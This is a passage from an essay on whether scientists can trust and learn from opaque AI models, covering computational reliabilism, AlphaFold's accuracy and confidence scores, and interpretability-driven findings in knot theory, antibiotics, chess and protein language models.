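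Peter Scholze's experience gives this view some support. In 2020 he asked people who work on formal proofs to check a theorem of his because, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, nobody else knew the subject well enough to be sure of the argument. They confirmed it after half a year, and Scholze said the work had taught him why his proof succeeded. But he had written the proof and understood most of it from the beginning. The four-colour theorem is a less encouraging precedent, because mathematicians still haven't found a proof that a person can check without a computer, fifty years after Appel and Haken announced theirs.

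AI systems can speed up explanation, as the drafts by Rubinstein and others show. They may also be able to extend a method before people understand it. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced a version of the Riemann proof for two more families of number systems, though not the ones that Hooley's theorem needs. An independent check found that the code compiles but assumes three outside theorems as axioms. Someone still has to confirm that those axioms match the published theorems.

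If Axiom's result holds up, it complicates Rav's argument. He thought that people lose new methods when they have only the answer, but an AI system may be able to take a method from one proof and use it in another without anyone explaining it. New theorems could then keep appearing while people understood less and less of mathematics. Thurston would have counted this as a failure even if every theorem was true, since he thought the purpose of mathematics was for people to understand it. Similarly, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said at the Stanford symposium that people might soon outsource thinking but couldn't outsource understanding.

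## Opaque models in the empirical sciences

Mathematicians can rely on Alpöge's proof before they understand it because a kernel has checked every step, but no kernel can check a prediction about the world. A neural network that predicts a protein's shape doesn't supply a logical derivation of that shape from the protein's chemical formula, and even a valid derivation could start from false assumptions about the chemistry. A biologist who wants to rely on the prediction can test it in the laboratory, check how often the network has been right before, or learn something about how the network works.

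### Reliability without surveying the steps

Philosophers first discussed this problem for computer simulations. Paul Humphreys called a process *essentially* opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. A 20-line program is opaque to a student only until she reads it, but a weather simulation with a trillion steps is essentially opaque to everyone, since checking one step per second would take more than 31,000 years.

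Humphreys traced this opacity to the need for speed, because people use computers to take more steps than they could take themselves. In a 2004 passage quoted in the lecture slides *In defense of reliabilist epistemology*, he concluded that computational science has to stop insisting on transparency, but he left open what should replace it.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, proposed a replacement that they call computational reliabilism. It builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared this to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was just luck. Applied to simulations, the argument goes roughly like this:

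1. Nobody can survey all the steps of a large simulation, so nobody can justify its results by surveying them.
2. A belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces true beliefs most of the time.
3. Some simulations are part of such a process.
4. Researchers can find out which ones from evidence outside the computation.
5. So researchers can be justified in believing the results of a simulation that they can't survey.

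Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek want researchers to give reasons for thinking it is, because otherwise the theory couldn't explain why scientists spend so much effort testing their simulations. Those reasons need support too, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where the chain of reasons ends.

They name four sources of evidence for the fourth premise. The strongest combines verification, which checks whether the program solves its equations correctly, with validation, which compares the results with measurements. The others are robustness (whether differently built models agree), the past successes and failures of the techniques, and expert knowledge. They consider expert knowledge weak by itself, though they think climate scientists have to rely on it more because they have too little data for thorough validation.

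Their example of robustness is a comparison by Ajelli and colleagues of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One simulated individual people with realistic networks of contacts, while the other divided the country into areas and assumed that people within an area mixed evenly. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second predicted that 5 to 10% more of the population would be infected. Such agreement is good evidence only if the models could have gone wrong in different ways. These two started from the same initial conditions, so a mistake there would have affected both.

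### When a good record may not carry over

Durán and Formanek themselves warn that a method with a history of success in one field can be unreliable in another. The same can happen within a single field.

Suppose a biologist tests a model on 1,000 proteins, of which 900 resemble proteins in its training data and 100 do not. The model gets 882 of the familiar proteins and 68 of the unfamiliar ones right, for an overall accuracy of 95%. If half of the proteins in her next project are unfamiliar, she should expect an accuracy of about 83%. She can work this out without looking inside the model, but only if she suspects that familiarity matters and scores the two groups separately; otherwise she will expect 95%.

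Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that experts often recommend updating a model regularly so that its performance doesn't decline as its data shift, but that few have considered how the updates affect the model's users. A doctor who has learned from experience which scans a system misreads may have to relearn this after an update, even if the new version is more accurate on average.

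Durán (2025) later extended the theory to machine learning in *Beyond transparency*, which argues that a model needs more than a record of good test scores to be reliable. He compares a model's reliability to that of a microscope, which depends on the laws of optics, on observers who know what they are looking at, and on a scientific community that can accept or reject what they report.

He illustrates this with a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a measure called AUC, which means that, given a random photograph from each group, it would rate the convicted or wanted person as more "criminal" about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy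 fell to 48%, so the original network had found some real difference between the photographs.

Durán says nobody is justified in calling a person a criminal on this basis, since facial features alone give no grounds for believing it. I think he is right about that but too quick to add that transparency wouldn't help. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West pointed out that the non-criminals in the published examples seemed to be smiling slightly. If the network relied on smiles, discovering this would explain its high score and show why the score is worthless. Durán allows in a footnote that an explanation of the model might reveal something like this.

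Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the basic idea but find two faults in it. First, it leaves out the user, in whose mind the beliefs form. In their example, a rescue robot labels an object "door, 100%". A developer knows the system's limits and looks again, while a new user may take the label as certain. The same output therefore leads to reliable beliefs in one person and unreliable ones in another. Second, the theory sets no threshold for how often a process must be right to count as reliable. Schmidt and Blatt think the threshold depends on what is at stake, so a rate that is good enough for sorting holiday photographs may be far too low for searching a suspected bomb laboratory.

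Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, questions whether evidence from outside a device can be enough to show that it is reliable, because its reliability depends on features of the device itself. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, objects that people demand too much of AI. Any inference from past cases to new ones can be wrong, even when people make it without AI, so requiring full transparency may hold AI to an unusually strict standard. This is a good reply to someone who wants certainty, but a biologist still needs tests on the right kind of protein to decide how uncertain a particular prediction is.

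### Whether opacity prevents understanding

Scientists usually want to understand the world as well as predict it. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model is what she calls link uncertainty, rather than the model's opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is meant to represent.

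One of her examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregated neighbourhoods. Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. After several rounds, the board was segregated, even though every coin would have stayed put with only 30% of its neighbours of its own kind. Everyone could see how the model worked, but it showed only how segregation *could* arise until researchers found some evidence, years later, that people's preferences do affect where they live. If institutional racism had turned out to be the only cause, the model would not have explained segregation in real cities, however transparent it was.

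Sullivan then argues that people can do without many details of a model. A climate model might need factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. A programmer can calculate them in several ways, and a climate scientist doesn't need to know which one the program uses. Sullivan later restates the point, saying that the problem of opacity lies largely outside the model, in its connection to the phenomenon it models.

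The comparison with factorials doesn't apply easily to neural networks. A scientist who doesn't know how a program calculates factorials still knows *what* it calculates and can work out any value herself. She usually doesn't know what a trained network calculates, because she can't state the rule it follows on new inputs. Schelling, by contrast, chose the rule for his coins and could reason about what would happen if he changed 30% to 50%.

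Whether Sullivan is right therefore depends on what counts as understanding. Her view is plausible if understanding only requires knowing that certain visible patterns in a skin mark are associated with cancer, since a network can reveal such patterns and doctors can confirm them. It is less plausible if understanding requires knowing why they are associated. The protein-folding program AlphaFold is a difficult case for her because its predictions match experiments very well, yet nobody has learned from it the general principle by which proteins fold. Stronger evidence for the link between the model and real proteins wouldn't supply that principle.

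### Suggestions and findings

Duede's *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* distinguishes between ideas that people then test by other means and outputs that they treat as findings in their own right. This distinction is one way to sort the scientific cases.

Predicting aftershocks is one of his examples of a harmless use. In 2018 DeVries, Viégas and colleagues divided the ground into blocks five kilometres across and trained a network to predict which blocks would have an aftershock in the year after a large earthquake. The best existing theory had an AUC of 0.583, barely better than the 0.5 that guessing would give, while the network reached 0.85. When the researchers compared the network's map of probabilities with maps of known physical quantities, they found that three measures of stress in the rock, which geophysicists had not thought relevant, accounted for nearly all the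 variation in the predictions.

Geophysicists can test these quantities on new earthquakes without using the network. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score of 0.85 with a model that had two adjustable numbers, whereas the network had more than 13,000. The network's success was therefore not evidence that aftershocks follow a complicated pattern that only deep learning could detect.

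An opaque model can still do harm at this stage, because it affects which ideas people test. If the model ranks a good idea near the bottom of a list of a million, nobody may ever look at it.

### AlphaFold's predictions and their errors

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. By 2020, after decades of slow and expensive laboratory work, researchers had collected about 170,000 structures. AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, has since predicted more than 200 million. Two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024.

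The best early evidence for AlphaFold came from a contest in 2020. The organisers gave the competitors the amino acid chains of proteins whose structures laboratories had determined but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 placed the backbone of a typical protein with an error of about 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best system. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 wide.)

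AlphaFold also estimates its own accuracy for each amino acid. The estimate refers to a score based on distances. Take one amino acid and all its neighbours within 15 ångströms in the true structure. Work out what share of these distances the prediction gets right to within 0.5 ångströms, then to within 1, 2 and 4, and average the four shares. If there are 20 neighbours and the prediction gets 12, 16, 18 and 20 of the distances right at those four tolerances, the score is

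$$\tfrac14(60 + 80 + 90 + 100) = 82.5.$$

For a new protein nobody knows the true distances, so AlphaFold predicts what the score would be. DeepMind's advice on reading the predicted scores is roughly as follows:

| Predicted score | How to treat this part of the structure |
|---|---|
| Above 90 | Very high confidence, usually including the side chains |
| 70 to 90 | The path of the backbone is generally good |
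| 50 to 70 | Low confidence, so use with caution |
| Below 50 | Do not interpret, as this part may have no fixed shape |

In 2021 AlphaFold gave 58% of the amino acids in human proteins a confidence score above 70, and 36% a score above 90. But the score covers only the local structure around each amino acid. In a protein with two rigid parts joined by a hinge, both parts can score above 90 while the angle between them is wrong. AlphaFold provides a second estimate for this kind of error, which users have to check separately.

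In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold predictions directly with X-ray measurements and found that many matched remarkably well. A prediction typically differed from the published structure by 1.0 ångström, while two crystals of the same protein differed from each other by 0.6. Even the highest-confidence predictions had errors about twice as large as those of good experimental structures, and about 10% of them were substantially wrong. AlphaFold 2 also did not account for other molecules that attach to a protein and can change its shape. The researchers recommended treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses".

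Biologists treat predicted protein structures as hypotheses when they use them to help determine a structure by experiment. X-rays scattered by a crystal make a pattern of spots, but the pattern lacks part of the information needed to reconstruct the protein. A prediction can supply a first guess at the missing part, and the researchers then adjust the structure until it fits the measurements. They can usually detect a bad guess because it won't fit.

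In drug discovery, predictions are tested later and less directly. Ren and colleagues (2023) wanted a molecule that would bind to CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer. The protein had no experimental structure, so they had a program design molecules to fit the structure AlphaFold predicted, made seven of them, and found one that bound to the real protein, all within 30 days. A second round produced a molecule that bound about 16 times as tightly. These measurements justify the claim that the molecules bind, but they support the predicted structure only weakly, since a molecule can bind for reasons the designers didn't intend.

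When researchers don't plan to test AlphaFold's predictions later, the predictions themselves serve as evidence. Suppose a biologist searches a million high-confidence predictions and finds an unusual shape in 2% of them. If around 10% of high-confidence predictions contain serious errors, the unusual shape might be one of those errors. She can reduce this risk by experimentally determining the structures of a random sample of the proteins.

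### Whether AlphaFold's predictions are knowledge

*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* presents the philosophical difficulty as three claims that can't all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge can't be "strongly opaque", meaning that no human knows the principle behind it or has any way to find it out.

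The first claim reflects how scientists behave, since they take structures from the database and use them without testing each one. The paper supports the second by comparing two predictions. We know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because its return follows from a known theory. But a person with a lottery ticket doesn't *know* that she will lose, even if the odds against her are a million to one, and knowing that AlphaFold is usually right seems similar. The paper gives up the third claim. It follows the philosopher Alexander Bird in holding that science as a whole can know something that no scientist has access to.

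This solution assumes that AlphaFold contains a principle of protein folding that nobody has managed to read. That may be true, but high accuracy doesn't prove it. In 2025 Masters, Mahmoud and Lill tested how AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems predict where small molecules attach to proteins. They altered a protein on the computer, replacing the amino acids that hold a molecule in place with ones that couldn't. The systems still mostly placed the molecule in the same pocket. This suggests that they had partly learned where such molecules usually go, rather than the physics that keeps them there.

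The second claim may be easier to give up. Every lottery ticket has the same odds, while AlphaFold's prediction and confidence score depend on the protein. In that respect AlphaFold is more like a measuring instrument whose errors people have studied.

The paper also argues that computational reliabilism fails here, because nobody can validate predictions for proteins whose structures are unknown. That claim is too strong. The 2020 contest tested AlphaFold on structures that its developers couldn't have seen, and Terwilliger's team measured how often its confident predictions are wrong. Such tests justify confidence in new predictions as long as the new proteins resemble the tested ones in the ways that affect accuracy. Without that resemblance, the predictions can be wrong, as the altered protein shows.

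### Learning something from the model

The cases so far mostly use a model's predictions. In a few studies, researchers have also used explanations of a model to find something new about the phenomenon it models.

The clearest success is in knot theory. A knot is a closed loop of string, and mathematicians describe knots by quantities that stay the same however someone moves the string without cutting it. Some are algebraic, such as a whole number called the signature, $\sigma$. Others are geometric and describe the shape of the space around the knot. Mathematicians suspected that the two kinds were connected but didn't know how.

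Davies and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric quantities. As *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* recounts, it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so some connection probably existed. To find out which quantities mattered, they used a simple feature attribution. For each geometric quantity $x_i$, they calculated how strongly a small change in it would affect the network's error $L$, and averaged this over the set $X$ of training examples:

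$$r_i = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Three quantities stood out. They were the two parts of a complex number $\mu$ and a number $\lambda$, which describe two loops on a tube around the knot. One loop goes around the tube and the other goes along it. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the "natural slope", which is the real part of $\lambda/\mu$, and guessed that it was close to twice the signature. They then constructed knots for which their first version of the conjecture failed, corrected it, and proved that

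$$|2\sigma - \text{slope}| \le c \cdot \text{vol} \cdot \text{inj}^{-3}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj is small if that space has a very narrow part. So the slope nearly determines the signature unless the space is large or very narrow somewhere. For the figure-eight knot, both the slope and the signature are 0.

The network doesn't appear in the proof, and Duede points out that the researchers could have found the three quantities without any attribution, by trying different combinations of inputs. Doubts about whether attributions are faithful therefore matter much less here than they would to a loan applicant. A misleading attribution would have wasted the mathematicians' time, but it couldn't have made them believe a false theorem.

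Wong and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to antibiotics. They tested 39,312 compounds on the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and found 512 that stopped it growing. They also tested which compounds harmed human cells. Networks trained on these results then scored about 12 million other compounds. To explain a high score, a search program removed atoms and bonds from the molecule, looking for a small fragment that the network would still rate as active. Compounds that shared such a fragment might belong to a new class of antibiotics, which chemists could study and improve as a group.

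The researchers tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that the active ones were more common in the classes suggested by these fragments. One class killed bacteria that resist standard antibiotics. In mice, two compounds from it reduced infections with MRSA, a resistant form of *S. aureus*, about tenfold.

The fragments explain the network's scores but not how the drug works. The team needed further experiments for that, which indicated that the compounds disrupt the difference in electric charge and acidity across the bacterium's membrane. The study didn't include a comparable search without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations sped up the discovery.

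Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people something learned by AlphaZero, a program that became far stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. They compared AlphaZero's internal activity for the line of play it chose with its activity for lines it rejected, and looked for patterns that separated the two. They kept a pattern only if they could use it to improve an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

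Four grandmasters then solved chess puzzles that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and solved a new set. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the new set. If the puzzles were equally hard and the grandmasters had learned nothing, the chance that all four would improve would be at most one in 16. This result is suggestive, but the study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual puzzles. The researchers did not describe the patterns in words, so the grandmasters learned from examples, much as Yang and colleagues' participants learned to predict an image classifier.

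Elana Simon and James Zou's InterPLM (2025) is one of the most informative attempts to interpret the inner workings of a scientific model. The paper examines ESM-2, a language model trained on the amino acid chains of proteins instead of sentences. Its individual neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. Simon and Zou therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express each layer's activity using a much larger set of "features", only a few of which can be active at once.

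They compared these features with what biologists had recorded about proteins, such as where other molecules attach. In a single layer, up to 2,548 features closely matched known biological concepts, compared with at most 46 neurons. As a control, they repeated the comparison on a model with scrambled weights, whose features identified individual amino acids but nothing more complex.

One feature responded to a short sequence called a Nudix box. It also responded to a protein for which one database listed no Nudix box, but another database confirmed that the protein has one. The feature had revealed a gap in the first database, a modest discovery since biologists already knew about Nudix boxes. Many other features match nothing in the databases, and researchers would have to run experiments to learn which of them represent unknown biology and which are accidents of training.

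### Illusions of understanding

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett, an anthropologist and a psychologist, warned in 2024 that AI could lead scientists to "produce more but understand less". They described three illusions. Scientists who have a model that predicts a subject well may believe they understand the subject more deeply than they do. They may think they are considering every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those AI can test. And they may think AI has no point of view, although it reflects its developers and training data.

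The first illusion has a well-known parallel in psychology. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how the devices work. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. In the earlier experiments, too, explanations often persuaded people without making them better judges. But few participants in any of these studies were scientists working on their own subject.

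Hao and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about the range of subjects that scientists study. They analysed 41.3 million research papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. AI use was also associated with a 4.6% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement among scientists with one another's work. These are correlations, and ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI. Still, Messeri and Crockett would expect a narrower range if researchers move towards questions with plenty of data.

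AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect in at least one respect. An Innovation Growth Lab analysis cited by Google DeepMind found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, and that these were more likely to differ from known ones. Here too, the users may already have been more productive. But the finding is evidence against the fear that biologists would stop doing experiments once they could download a prediction.

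Publication counts can't show whether the scientists understood more. The chess study tested understanding more directly, because the grandmasters had to choose moves in positions they hadn't seen before instead of saying how much they had learned. Researchers could test biologists in a similar way by asking them, before and after they work with AlphaFold, to predict how a mutation will change a protein. The researchers could then make the mutation in the laboratory to check the predictions.
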